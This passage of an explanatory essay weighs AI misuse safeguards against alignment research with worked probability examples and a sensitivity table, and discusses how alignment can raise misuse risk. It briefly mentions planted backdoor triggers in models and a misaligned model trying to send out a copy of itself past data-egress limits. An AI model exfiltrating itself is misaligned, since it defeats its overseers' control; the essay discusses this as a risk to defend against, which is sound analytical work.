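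1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that misalignment will cause a catastrophe unless research prevents it, and that the research has a 15% chance of working. The chance that the research averts a catastrophe is

0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.

With these invented figures, the two efforts are equally valuable if they cost the same and the catastrophes are equally bad, even though only one calculation starts with a certainty. The table shows the effect of changing one figure.

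| Change | Misuse safeguards | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attackers are only 90% certain to exist | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| Catastrophic uplift has a 5% chance | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Catastrophic uplift has a 30% chance | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Safeguards work 10% of the time | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Catastrophic misalignment has a 10% chance | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Research has a 30% chance of working | 0.03 | 0.06 |

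As before, a 10% doubt about whether attackers exist hardly matters. The other changes are well within the range of reasonable disagreement, and each makes one effort at least twice as valuable as the other, so the ranking depends on those uncertain figures.

The comparison also depends on how bad each catastrophe would be. If a misuse catastrophe killed 10 million people and a misaligned AI killed all eight billion, the safeguards would save 300,000 lives on average and the research 240 million. That gap would be much smaller for someone who thinks engineered diseases could kill billions. If the misaligned AI instead killed one million people, the research would save only 30,000 on average. Cost matters too, because an effort that achieves the same result for a tenth of the money is the better place to start.

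### How each danger affects the other

Progress on either misuse or misalignment can change the other, although the comparison so far has treated them as independent. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many alignment methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. Their concern is AGI, defined as AI superior to humans at virtually all intellectual work. A person would struggle to carry out a long, complicated plan with a system that ignores instructions. Training that makes the system predictable and helpful makes it more useful to everyone who controls it, including a would-be dictator.

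Designers could also use the same methods to replace a system's good aims with bad ones. Even corrigible systems, which accept correction from people, are open to this misuse, since they may accept it from anyone who replaces their rightful operators.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this trade-off is avoidable. A system might serve everyone's interests instead of its owner's, or firmly resist misuse. Training today's models to refuse harmful requests is a modest attempt at such resistance, but a little further training can undo it. They also recommend measures that should reduce both dangers, such as outside risk assessments before release and less racing between developers.

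To add the trade-off to the comparison, suppose that successful alignment research would raise the chance of catastrophic misuse from 10% to 15%. Since the research has a 15% chance of succeeding, it adds 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 to the risk of a misuse catastrophe, and its net benefit falls from 0.03 to 0.0225. The research is still worth doing, but it has lost a quarter of its value, and misuse safeguards have become more important.

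Some work helps with both misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo compared searching for a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a model with searching for a model that would suddenly change its behaviour on its own. Both involve looking for rare inputs that produce radically different behaviour. Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems are another plausible example. The company introduced them to stop people stealing its models, but they would also slow a misaligned model that tried to send out a copy of itself. Work of this kind is less likely to be wasted, because it can be useful against either danger.

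The value of safeguards that work only against misuse depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If it is so hard that misaligned AI will probably destroy humanity, stopping every terrorist would not be enough to save us. Suppose misuse has a 10% chance of causing extinction and misalignment, independently, has a 20% chance. Humanity's chance of escaping both is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Safeguards that work 30% of the time reduce the misuse risk to 7%, which raises the chance of survival by 2.4 percentage points, to 74.4%.

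If the chance of extinction from misalignment were 90%, the same safeguards would raise the chance of survival by 0.3 percentage points, from 9% to 9.3%. Alignment research with a 3% chance of working would raise it by about 2.4 points. If alignment were easy, and the chance of extinction from misalignment were 1%, the safeguards would add about 3 points, and research with a 15% chance of working would add about 0.1.

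The calculation applies less well to misuse that kills millions but leaves most people alive. Preventing such an attack would be worthwhile even if a worse disaster came 20 years later, because the people saved would live for those 20 years.
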